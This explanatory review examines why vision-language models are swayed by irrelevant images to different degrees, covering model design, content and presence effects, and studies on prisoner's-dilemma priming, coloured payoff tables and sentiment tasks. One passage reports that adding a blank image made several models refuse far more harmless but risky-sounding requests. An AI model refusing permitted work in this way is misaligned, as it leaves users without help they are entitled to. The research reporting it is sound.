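# Why some vision-language models are more easily swayed by images than others

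## How vision-language models take in an image, and what susceptibility to it means

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. People use these models to read scanned documents, explain charts and answer questions about photographs, and developers build them into software agents that work from screenshots. When several models are given the same image and question, the image changes some models' answers much more than others', even when it has nothing to do with the question. Accuracy scores do not capture this difference. The cause might lie in the network that processes the image, the way image and text are combined, the language model itself, or the training.

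### From pixels to the next word

Most current models share a design that *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) divides into three components. A *vision encoder* turns the image into a list of vectors, each a row of numbers. A *connector* converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The *language model backbone*, first trained on text alone, produces the answer.

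*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small model of this kind, built for cybersecurity work in Spanish, in enough detail to follow one image through it. The image enters as a square of 384 by 384 pixels, which the encoder cuts into 27 rows of 27 patches, 729 in all. The encoder's attention layers update each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the others, producing 1,152 numbers that describe the patch in the context of the whole picture. The connector, a two-layer network, expands each vector to 4,096 numbers and then reduces it to 2,048, the width of the backbone's own word vectors. The result is 729 *visual tokens*. (A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, usually a word or part of one.) The visual tokens go into reserved slots in the prompt, and the backbone then processes them as it does text. A one-sentence question may come to 20 tokens, so the picture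 fills far more of the input than the words do.

Written out, in a notation close to that of *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), the encoder $V$ and the connector $C$ turn an image $x$ into $E = C(V(x))$, here a table of 729 rows and 2,048 columns. The backbone then gives every token $w$ in its vocabulary a score $z_w$, and the scores become probabilities:

$$p(w \mid \text{image, text}) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

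Raising the temperature setting $T$ makes the probabilities more even. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. An image can change an answer only by changing these scores. Suppose the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no", "yes" scores one unit higher, and $T = 1$. The model then answers "yes" 73% of the time. An image that raises the score of "no" by one unit reduces that to 50%.

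Different models turn the same picture into different amounts of input. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models accept images at their original size and merge each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted the visual tokens in the 8-billion-parameter version and found 64 for a blank square 256 pixels wide and 2,304 for one 1,536 pixels wide. In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) instead condensed 729 vectors into 64 for their model Idefics2.

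Developers join image and text in two ways. *Token insertion* places the image vectors in the language model's input sequence, as in the example above. *Cross-attention fusion* keeps the image vectors outside that sequence and adds layers to the language model that let text positions read from those vectors. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) lists LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL among the many models that use token insertion, and Flamingo and Llama 3-V among the few that use cross-attention.

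### How the encoder learns, and what happens afterwards

The encoder usually comes from *contrastive training* on images with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced the best-known example, CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs taken from the internet. Training runs an image encoder and a text encoder side by side on a batch of $N$ pairs. Of the $N \times N$ possible pairings, $N$ are real; training pulls the two vectors of each real pair towards the same direction and pushes the other $N^2 - N$ apart. In CLIP the captions in a batch compete for each image, and the images for each caption. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, removed the competition. Their method, SigLIP, treats every pairing as a separate yes-or-no question, with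 the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-z_{ij}(t\,\mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_j + b)}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_j$ are the image and text vectors, $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for any other, and $t$ and $b$ are numbers that training adjusts.

Either way, the encoder learns to represent what captions tend to mention, which is useful to a language model. The *STEP3-VL Technical Report* (2026) compares a language-aligned encoder with DINOv3, an encoder strong on purely visual tasks, and reports that the model with DINOv3 learned slowly. Newer encoders add other training objectives. For example, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added caption writing and the prediction of masked parts of the image. CLIP and SigLIP by themselves are *dual encoders*, which score how well an image matches a text and generate nothing, though some papers call them vision-language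 models too.

Once the encoder exists, developers train the combined model in stages. At each stage they update some parts and *freeze* others, leaving the frozen parts' parameters unchanged.

| Stage | Typical material | Vision encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretraining | Images with captions | Trained, beside a text encoder | Not yet present | Not involved |
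| Alignment | Captions, text in images | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |
| Joint pretraining (many recent models) | Web pages, documents, questions, plain text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Instruction tuning | Questions and requests with good answers | Frozen or trained | Trained | Trained |
| Preference tuning | Ranked or scored answers | Often frozen; practice varies | Varies | Trained |

"Alignment" here means fitting the image vectors to the language model, not making the model safe. Some papers use the word for preference tuning.

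Training recipes differ a good deal within this scheme. The common LLaVA recipe, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) follows, trains the connector alone, then trains it together with the language model, and keeps the encoder frozen throughout. Qwen3-VL's developers trained the connector alone on 67 billion tokens, then all parts together on about 2.1 trillion. Keye-VL-2.0, a June 2026 model, was trained in the same order, with all parts trained on about 1 trillion and then 2 trillion tokens before a last stage for long inputs, according to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) instead reports keeping a language model of 743 billion parameters frozen throughout and linking it to an encoder with a connector of 50 million. The way such a language model handles images has to come from habits it acquired on text, whereas trillions of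 tokens of joint training could have changed those habits in Qwen3-VL.

Preference tuning shapes a model's refusals and manner as well as its skill. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this stage for Qwen3-VL as reinforcement learning, part of which targets human preferences. Two models with identical parts could react differently to the same picture after this stage.

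### Content effects and presence effects

*Visual bias* is a systematic shift in a model's answers caused by image content that should not affect them. *Susceptibility* is the size of that shift for a given model, image set, task and measure. The definition includes all four because changing any one of them can change the measured size.

An invented example shows why one number may not be enough. Two models each decide 200 times on the same loan application, and the text never changes. One condition has no image, another has a photograph of a sunny beach, and a third has a photograph of a storm. The table shows the number of refusals.

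| | No image | Beach | Storm | Content effect (storm minus beach) | Presence effect (average of both pictures minus no image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60 | 90 | 100 | 10 of 200 (5 points) | 35 of 200 (17.5 points) |
| Model Q | 100 | 80 | 120 | 40 of 200 (20 points) | 0 |

The *content effect* is how much a model's answers differ between two kinds of image, and the *presence effect* is how much they differ between having any image and having none. An experimenter who compared only the two photographs would find model P nearly immune, although any picture makes it harsher. The two photographs move model Q's refusals in opposite directions from the *baseline rate*, the 100 refusals without an image, so neither shift is visible in the average.

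A blank picture isolates the effect of an image simply being present. Zhang and colleagues attached the same blank white canvas to 100 harmless requests that sound risky and counted how often each model refused. Adding the canvas raised refusals from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini, and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed (16% to 13%). On plainly neutral instructions, the canvas changed the refusal rate by 2 points or less in three of the four models. The 100 risky-sounding requests all concerned deception or harassment, a flaw Zhang and colleagues found themselves. In a second sample covering ten topics, the added refusals were spread across all kinds of subject. All four models have newer successors, so these findings are about particular versions.

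To test whether the canvas affects refusals only by making the input longer, Zhang and colleagues padded requests to Qwen3-VL-8B with filler text to the same number of tokens. The model refused 54% of the time with the longest padding, the same rate as without padding, and 86% of the time with a canvas of equal length.

They also tried a clip-art line drawing unrelated to the requests. GPT-4o mini refused 13% of requests without an image, 43% with the canvas and 44% with the drawing, which shows a presence effect and almost no content effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 11%, 34% and 63%, so the choice of picture mattered about as much as its presence. Some of the difference between the two pictures may come from size, since the drawing had about twice as many pixels and refusals also varied with pixel count. Experiments on the influence of pictures do not always separate the two effects.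 Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, recorded a baseline without images and noticed that some models shifted with any image, but treated this as outside the study's scope.

Measuring the effect of an image's content also requires a carefully chosen comparison image. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures how far a model relies on a misleading cue by subtracting its error rate on a matched edit that does not mislead from its error rate on a misleading edit. For written words, the misleading edit pastes in the name of an object that is absent from the image, and the matched edit pastes in the name of one that is present. Both images contain a pasted word, so the subtraction cancels out any effect a pasted word has regardless of what it says.

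### Moved by the wrong picture, unmoved by the right one

In the cases so far, the picture should not have affected the answer. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer when a relevant picture changes. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, call this visual ignorance. One of their tests pairs a picture of an ordinary ostrich with a picture of an ostrich edited to have a third leg, and asks how many legs the animal has. Over 197 pairs of this kind, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from 2025, gave the correct count for 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the edited ones. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that after experimenters erased an object from a photograph, models often still said confidently that it was there.

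This second failure can look like robustness. A model whose answers did not depend on images at all would have a content effect of exactly zero and would top any ranking of resistance to irrelevant pictures, but it would be useless in the ostrich example. A low susceptibility score therefore has at least two possible explanations: the model extracted the distracting feature and its answer rightly did not depend on it, or the model never extracted the feature. Experimenters can tell these apart with a *manipulation check*, a separate test of whether the model perceived the feature whose influence they are measuring. In the loan example, they would ask the model what the weather is in each photograph.

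Passing the check still leaves some doubt, because information can be present in a model and have little influence on its output. Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers on the intermediate layers of their models and could often recover the correct leg count, although the final answer was wrong. Adding a version of the same task in which the picture should matter would therefore help show whether the answers change when they should.

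Ordinary benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute for such a test because, as *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) points out, a high score doesn't show whether a model used the image or knew the answer from the question alone. Zhou and colleagues blurred benchmark images step by step until no outlines remained. On RePOPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were still marked correct.

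### Putting a number on it

Experimenters measure the size of an effect in several ways. The last column shows each measure for the content effect in model Q, which refused 80 of 200 times with the beach and 120 of 200 times with the storm.

| Measure | Definition | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | One rate minus the other | 60% − 40% = 20 points |
| Cohen's d | Difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups | 2, if there were many pictures of each kind and their counts had a standard deviation of 20 |
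| Phi | Correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here picture and answer; 0 means no link | 0.20 |
| Odds ratio | Odds of the answer with one picture, divided by the odds with the other; 1 means no effect | (120/80) ÷ (80/120) = 2.25 |
| Eta squared | Share of the total variance in the answers that the picture accounts for | 0.04 |

The same gap of 40 answers in 200 can be reported as a d of 2, which sounds enormous, or an eta squared of 0.04, which sounds negligible. The two measures may also rank a group of models differently.

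Researchers often attribute differences between models to "architecture", a word that in this literature often means the whole model, including its training. Zhou and colleagues count two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and one LLaVA model as three architectures, although all three use token insertion. Ong credits architectures and training procedures together. Zhang and colleagues point out that a comparison of hosted with open models changes six things at once: the model family, the pretraining, the later safety training, the vision encoder, the serving software and any filter the vendor has added. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, they ruled out the last two by running the same weights through a commercial host and on their own machines, and found that refusal rates differed by at most 3 points. Testing the encoder requires a different experiment. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, for example, swaps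 the vision encoder and keeps the rest of the model and its training the same.

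## Pictures of kindness and selfishness in a prisoner's dilemma

In April 2026 Ong, of ST Engineering in Singapore, published an experiment in which six vision-language models chose between cooperating and defecting, each time with an unrelated picture of a kind or a selfish person attached. Five of the six defected more often with the selfish pictures. Meta's Llama 3.2 defected equally often with both, and Ong calls for research into what makes it resilient and whether other models could become resilient too. However, how resilient it appears depends on the comparison used.

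### The game and its wording

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In Ong's version, both lose 1 dollar if both cooperate and 3 dollars if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 5 dollars. Defecting costs a player less whatever the other does (0 dollars instead of 1, or 3 instead of 5). But if both defect, each loses 3 dollars when they could have lost 1. If the same players meet repeatedly, opening with cooperation can reduce a player's total losses, because the other player may cooperate in return. So neither choice is wrong, and the experiment measures a change in a model's inclination, not a loss of accuracy.

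The prompt tells the model that the players meet repeatedly, but it also says every time that no rounds have been played yet. So the 200 "rounds" Ong ran with each picture are 200 separate opening moves. There was no opponent, and no answer affected a later one.

Ong kept the name of the game out of the prompt because of an earlier text-only experiment, reported in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026). In that experiment, Ong swapped the payoffs so that "defect" had the consequences of cooperating and "cooperate" those of defecting. A model that based its choices on the payoffs would have reversed them. When the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo chose "cooperate" in all 20 runs of every condition, swapped or not. Ong then replaced the two words with X and Y and removed the prisoners from the prompt. With this wording and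 no reasoning step, swapping the payoffs raised the share of Y answers from 25% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 90% for Mistral-Nemo.

The picture experiment uses the neutral wording but labels the options C and D, the usual abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect" in writing about the game. Some models may have recognised the game and answered partly from patterns learned in training. That would affect their baseline rates more than the comparison between the two kinds of picture, since the text is the same for both.

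### What the pictures changed

Ong used three image generators to make 30 pictures of people being kind and helpful and 30 of people being selfish and aggressive. The generator built into GPT-4o tended to produce similar pictures. Some had the same characters in the same arrangement, with burgers in place of money, so the sets contain fewer than 30 distinct scenes.

Ong's prompt did not mention the picture. In an earlier test, *Kiss up, Kick down* (2024) told the model that the attached picture was its own avatar before it played a bargaining game, which gave it some reason to match its behavior to the avatar. Ong's prompt gave no such reason, so a systematic shift in the models' answers counts as visual bias.

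The table gives the average number of defections in 200 answers. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in the expected direction, if both kinds of picture had the same effect.

| Model | Temperature | Kind pictures | Selfish pictures | Content effect (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.0005 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.0 | 3.2 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 0.00003 |
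| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 | 183.4 | 193.5 | 5.0 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.7 | 59.6 | 76.8 | 8.6 | 0.000002 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.7 | 126.3 | 146.5 | 10.1 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.7 | 158.8 | 158.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and have newer successors. Their temperatures differ because Ong raised the setting for models that otherwise gave nearly the same answer every time. Even so, GPT-4o almost never defected. With selfish pictures, it defected in only 3 answers in 200, which is five times its rate with kind ones.

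Pixtral has the largest difference in percentage points, but Qwen2.5-VL has the largest Cohen's d (1.97, against 1.24 for Pixtral), because its counts varied less among pictures of the same kind.

### Is Llama 3.2 unaffected by images?

Ong also ran 200 rounds with no picture. Llama 3.2 defected in 172 of them, compared with about 159 when it had a picture of either kind, a drop of 6.6 points. The kind of picture made no difference. Pixtral's rate changed much more, and even pictures of kindness made it less cooperative. It defected 74 times without a picture, 126 times with the kind pictures and 147 times with the selfish ones. Its presence effect is 31 points, three times its content effect.

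Each baseline comes from a single set of 200 answers, and chance alone typically throws the count off by about 5 for Llama 3.2 and 7 for Pixtral. Pixtral's shift of 62 is far larger than that. Llama's shift of 13 is a little more than twice its chance error, so it is probably real, but a second run of the baseline would be an easy way to check.

A presence effect can also appear as lost accuracy. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an image taken from a different question lowered accuracy below the text-only level by a median of 5.0 points across 13 models. Random noise in place of the image did less damage, with a median difference of 2.1 points.

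The variation among pictures is another sign that images affected Llama 3.2. If the model had the same 79% chance of defecting with every picture, its number of defections in 200 answers would vary from picture to picture with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.79 \times 0.21} \approx 6$. Ong reports a standard deviation of 17 for both kinds of picture. Some pictures must therefore have made Llama 3.2 defect considerably more than others did, but not because they showed kindness or selfishness. The drawing style or the number of people might be responsible, but Ong's tables average over all pictures of each kind, so they can't be used to check. For comparison, Qwen2.5-VL had standard deviations of 13 and 12.

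Ong did not check whether the models recognised the people in the pictures as kind or selfish, so Llama may have shown no content effect only because it did not recognise the behaviour.

Another problem is the lack of neutral pictures. Qwen2.5-VL defected 80 times without a picture, 60 times with the kind pictures and 77 times with the selfish ones. Perhaps only kindness mattered, or perhaps any picture lowers the model's defection rate and selfishness raises it again. Neutral pictures, such as pictures of furniture, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

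### Red and green payoffs

In another test, Ong moved the payoffs from the text into an image of a two-by-two table. In one version, the cell for mutual cooperation was green and the cell for mutual defection was red. The other version swapped the colours but kept the same payoffs. Each model answered 1,000 times per version.

| Model | Defections, cooperation green | Defections, defection green | p-value |
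|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 82 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17 | 21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 380 | 964 | below 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 408 | 463 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 30 | 123 | below 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 582 | 600 | 0.41 |

With a coloured table, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from defecting 38% of the time to 96%, by far the largest shift in either experiment. Ong remarks that priming changed defection rates by only about 5 to 10 percent and may not matter in some uses. That description fits the results for pictures of people, but not Gemini's results with the coloured table.

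Claude had the second-largest Cohen's d of the six models with the pictures of people (1.63) but the smallest effect with the coloured tables. Gemini had the second-smallest Cohen's d with the pictures of people (0.75) and the largest effect with the tables. Gemini's shift with the pictures of people was statistically significant and, in percentage points, nearly as large as Claude's, so Ong overstates the result by describing Gemini as resistant to them. Gemini also defected in all 200 rounds without a picture, so selfish pictures could not have raised its defection rate.

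Unlike the pictures of people, the coloured table is needed for the model to know the payoffs. Llama 3.2 defected in 58% and 60% of the rounds, but a model that could not read the table might defect just as often. Pixtral was the only model that Ong tested on reading the table.

The colour test also uses just one pair of images, so even a very small p-value shows only that a model's answers to these two images differ. Showing that green attracts the model in general would require testing other shades and table layouts.

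In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used many more images but tested four older open models. They made images of 100 short sentences, each containing positive and negative words, and coloured either the positive or the negative words. The models then classified each sentence as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Qwen2-VL-7B's average score rose by up to 0.42 when the positive words were green or blue and fell by up to 0.48 when the negative words were red. The average scores of two LLaVA models changed by at most 0.06.

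The ranking changed when Ide and colleagues used longer texts, with the positive words in one half and the negative words in the other. Qwen2-VL-7B no longer responded to colour and always followed the second half of the text. Idefics2, which had come second on the short sentences, became the most sensitive. Sensitivity to colour therefore depended on the layout of the text as well as on the model. The LLaVA models also did very badly at answering questions about longer passages shown as images, so their lack of response to colour may be partly due to poor reading.

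### Three attempts to weaken the effect

Ong's simplest countermeasure was to begin the question with "Ignoring the image,". Another, tried only on the three open models, was to ask for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The table shows how many more times out of 200 each model defected with selfish pictures than with kind ones. The p-values in brackets are for the change in this difference compared with using no countermeasure.

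| Model | No countermeasure | "Ignoring the image" | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 0.6 (0.008) | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.3 | 6.1 (0.07) | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3 | 2.5 (0.12) | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.5 | 14.3 (0.26) | 4.4 (0.003) |
| Pixtral-12B | 19.0 | 15.4 (0.14) | 1.4 (0.002) |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.6 | −2.3 (0.17) | −5.4 (0.02) |

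(These gaps differ slightly from those in the first table. The published averages for the selfish pictures fit a set of 29, whereas the paired differences fit all 30.)

The instruction to ignore the image clearly worked only for GPT-4o, where it removed about 2 defections in 200. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-VL's average over both kinds of picture rose from 68 to 84, close to the 80 it had without a picture, but the gap between the two kinds hardly shrank. The instruction may therefore have undone the presence effect and left the content effect in place. Pixtral's average stayed at about 135, far above the 74 without a picture, so the instruction did not undo the presence effect there.

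Step-by-step reasoning nearly closed the gap for Pixtral and reduced it by about three quarters for Qwen2.5-VL. Both models also defected more overall, with Pixtral going from 136 to 162 times out of 200 and Qwen2.5-VL from 68 to 117. These counts are too far below 200 for a ceiling effect to explain the smaller gap. With reasoning, Pixtral gave nearly the same mix of answers whatever the picture. The standard deviations of its counts across pictures fell from 25 and 22 to 7 and 9, not far above what chance would produce. Ong's prompt for this condition also included instructions to plan ahead and consider the other player's thinking, which may account for part of the benefit.

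Reasoning does not always protect models. In Ong's text-only experiment, it could strengthen a habit. When the prompt used the words "cooperate" and "defect" but did not name the game, swapping the payoffs raised GPT-4o's defections from 0 to 14 of 20 without reasoning, but only to 7 of 20 with it. When it reasoned, GPT-4o identified the game and misread the swapped payoffs.

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) shifted models' choices by adding vectors associated with emotions to their internal activations, without using pictures. Averaged over several games, 18 of 23 small models moved further from their neutral choices when they reasoned step by step. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the results were mixed, and four of the six vision-language models moved less with reasoning, two of them only slightly.

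Ong suggests that reasoning amplified the images' influence on Llama 3.2, which had been small without reasoning, but the evidence for this is weak. With reasoning, Llama 3.2 defected 142 times with the kind pictures and 136 times with the selfish ones, the reverse of the effect in the other models. The difference is not statistically significant in Ong's one-sided test (p = 0.11), and because it goes against the prediction, a two-sided value of about 0.22 is more appropriate.

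The p-value of 0.02 in the table is for the change from +0.6 to −5.4, or 3 percentage points. This is one of nine such comparisons, and if none of the countermeasures had any effect, at least one p-value this low would still occur about 13% of the time. Reasoning did lower Llama's overall rate, from 159 to 139. It is unknown whether reasoning also changed the presence effect, because Ong's tables include no rounds with reasoning but without a picture.

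For the last countermeasure, Ong masked some of the visual tokens from the coloured tables so that the model could not use them. The aim was to remove the colours' influence while keeping the payoffs readable. This method requires access to the model's attention values, which record how strongly each token draws on the others, and Ong applied it only to Pixtral. One version masked the visual tokens that received the least attention overall, and the other masked those that received the least from the words of the prompt. To check that Pixtral could still read the table, Ong asked it eight questions about each colour version, such as how much player A loses if both defect.

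The colour effect shrank steadily once Ong masked more than 70% of the tokens, but it remained statistically significant until 90%. At 80%, Pixtral's written reasoning already showed that it could not make out anything in the image, and its few correct answers looked like guesses. The colours therefore still influenced its choices after the numbers had become unreadable, perhaps because a shaded cell spreads its colour over many patches, whereas a number occupies only a few.

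### Architecture, and evidence from newer models

Ong leaves it to future work to find out which differences in architecture and training explain the variation among the models. The experiments varied the pictures, colours, prompt and masking, but not the models' design. Llama 3.2 uses cross-attention fusion, but it also has its own backbone, training data and preference tuning, and comparing six finished models can't separate the effects of these differences.

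Images had a clear effect on a larger version of Llama 3.2, with 90 billion parameters, in another test. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* presented dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, either as text or as an image containing both the scene and the text. Given text, the model chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 when acting would cost ten lives for every one saved, and 0.6 when it would save ten for every one lost. Given the image, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers. The model could transcribe the text in the images almost perfectly, so it probably wasn't misreading the dilemmas. This task differs from Ong's because the image contained the whole problem instead of accompanying it, but the result still makes it unlikely that the Llama 3.2 family is generally resistant to images.

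No direct replication of Ong's experiment on newer models seems to have appeared by early October 2026. One related decision test, *ABHBench* (2026), compares a text-only dilemma about sacrificing an android for information with a version that adds images and a longer story. GPT-4.1 mini chose the sacrifice every time in the text-only version and never in the illustrated one. Nine of the 12 models differed between the two versions, at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. The story changed along with the images, so either could be the cause.

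*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models chose between two pictures of a product, a house, a job candidate or a hotel. An image editor had changed features such as the lighting, the background or a candidate's clothes, with instructions to keep the subject itself the same. Simply asking the editor to make a picture more appealing raised its chance of being chosen by 20 to 40 percentage points over the original, on average across the models. The pictures were the options, so they should affect the choice to some degree, and human participants also preferred the edited versions.

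The nine models include Llama 4 Maverick, a successor to Llama 3.2. When Cherep and colleagues matched pictures from three editing methods against one another, Llama 4 Maverick chose those from the most successful method 77% of the time and those from the least successful 14% of the time. Qwen3-VL 235B did so 77% and 13% of the time. On this task, at least, Llama 4 Maverick was about as responsive to changes in a picture as Qwen3-VL, which belongs to a family that Ong found susceptible.

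## Two other tests that rank the models differently

In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama 3.2 was the only one of Ong's six models whose choices did not depend on what the pictures showed. Seven months earlier, Yoshida, Sakajo and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Priming Effect on Large-scale Vision Language Models*, had tested the same versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL on other tasks, including judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. On that task, a misleading picture lowered Llama 3.2's accuracy about twice as much as Qwen2.5-VL's. In a test from 2024, Claude Haiku was one of the least affected models with one page layout and the most affected with another.

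### Emoji beside sentences, photographs beside questions

Yoshida and colleagues used two tasks that need only text. In one, a model decides whether each of 1,821 sentences is positive or negative. In the other, it answers 13,307 factual questions, such as what position the ice hockey player Roman Turek plays. They added one of four kinds of image to each sentence or question.

| Image | Beside a sentence | Beside a factual question |
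|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Emoji with the correct sentiment | Picture from the Wikipedia article on the subject |
| Misleading | Emoji with the opposite sentiment | One of two pictures chosen in advance for that type of question |
| Unrelated | Neutral emoji | Guiding picture from a different question |
| Noise | Random pixels | Random pixels |

Yoshida and colleagues calculated the probability that a model gave to each candidate answer and counted the most probable one as its choice, instead of having the model write out an answer. Apart from the noise, the sentiment test uses only three pictures, one emoji for each sentiment. But it includes a manipulation check that Ong's experiment lacks, and all four models passed it by correctly classifying the emotion of each emoji.

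The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Model | Text only | Guiding | Misleading | Unrelated | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.2 | 93.0 | 80.8 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| | mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.1 | 95.0 | 79.6 | 89.0 | 83.6 |
| | Phi-3.5-vision | 90.9 | 99.8 | 16.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| Factual questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.1 | 57.7 | 43.3 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
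| | mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 50.5 | 56.9 | 46.7 | 47.4 | 50.6 |
| | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 65.2 | 72.6 | 57.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| | Phi-3.5-vision | 53.0 | 61.8 | 46.1 | 49.4 | 52.0 |

Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model from 2024, scored 16.4% with the misleading emoji, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It mostly gave the emoji's sentiment instead of the sentence's, and did so confidently. Yoshida and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which for Phi-3.5 grew from 2 percentage points without an image to 66 with the misleading emoji. But on the factual questions, Phi-3.5 was no more affected than the others. A misleading picture lowered its accuracy by 6.9 points, compared with 7.3 for Llama 3.2.

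Llama 3.2 also lost 8.5 points on the sentiment task when the image was only noise. This is a presence effect, and it went the other way in mPLUG-Owl3, where noise raised accuracy by 5.9 points. Yoshida and colleagues report an average change of only about 0.5 points across models and tasks, but this average is small because gains and losses cancel out. There is other evidence that images can lower Llama 3.2's accuracy. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025), models had to work out which abstract figure a description referred to. Most did worse without the pictures of the figures, but Llama 3.2 usually did better.

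On the factual questions, much of the harm came from adding any irrelevant photograph. Unrelated pictures lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points, and misleading ones lowered it by only another 1 to 3. The guiding pictures are harder to interpret, because a photograph of Turek in his equipment may contain real evidence that he is a goaltender, and a model that improves by using that evidence is not showing visual bias.

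### Measuring shifts that leave the answer unchanged

An image can make the correct answer less probable without making the model choose another one. To detect such shifts, Yoshida and colleagues adapted a measure called *facilitation* from earlier work on text-only models:

$$F = \log P(\text{target} \mid \text{text, image 1}) - \log P(\text{target} \mid \text{text, image 2})$$

The target is the correct answer, image 1 is the picture of interest, and image 2 is always noise. If the answer has several tokens, the log-probability is the average over them. A positive $F$ means the picture made the correct answer more probable than noise did.

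For Phi-3.5 on the sentiment task, the average log-probability of the correct word was −4.88 with the misleading emoji and −2.54 with noise. So $F = -4.88 - (-2.54) = -2.34$. Since $e^{-2.34} \approx 0.10$, the misleading emoji made the correct word about a tenth as probable as noise did. (The paper's main results give −2.685 for this case, so its two tables agree only roughly.)

For Llama 3.2, facilitation was negative even though the guiding emoji improved accuracy. The log-probability of the correct word was −12.08 with the guiding emoji and −11.38 with noise, so $F$ was −0.70. The emoji therefore roughly halved the probability of the correct word, yet accuracy was 95.0% with the emoji and 83.6% with noise. Both results are possible because accuracy depends only on which candidate word is more probable. If the emoji made both words less probable, but reduced the wrong word's probability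 by a larger factor, $F$ would be negative while accuracy rose.

A log-probability of −12 is a probability of about six in a million, so Llama 3.2 would almost never have begun its reply with the word being tested, at least in the form that Yoshida and colleagues scored. The result may therefore be a poor guide to what a user would see.

### Was Llama 3.2 really affected more than Qwen2.5-VL?

The models' ranking depends on which condition the misleading image is compared with. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model's accuracy was with the misleading image than in each of four other conditions.

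| Compared with | Sentiment: Llama 3.2 | Sentiment: Qwen2.5-VL | Factual: Llama 3.2 | Factual: Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.5 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Noise | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Unrelated image | 9.4 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Guiding image | 15.4 | 12.2 | 14.7 | 14.4 |

Measured against text alone, Llama's loss is about twice Qwen's on sentiment, but only about 1.3 times as large on the factual questions. Measured against noise, Qwen's loss is larger, because noise had already lowered Llama's accuracy. The last row most closely matches Ong's comparison of kind with selfish pictures, since it compares two meaningful images. There, Llama 3.2 is slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-VL on sentiment and level with it on the factual questions.

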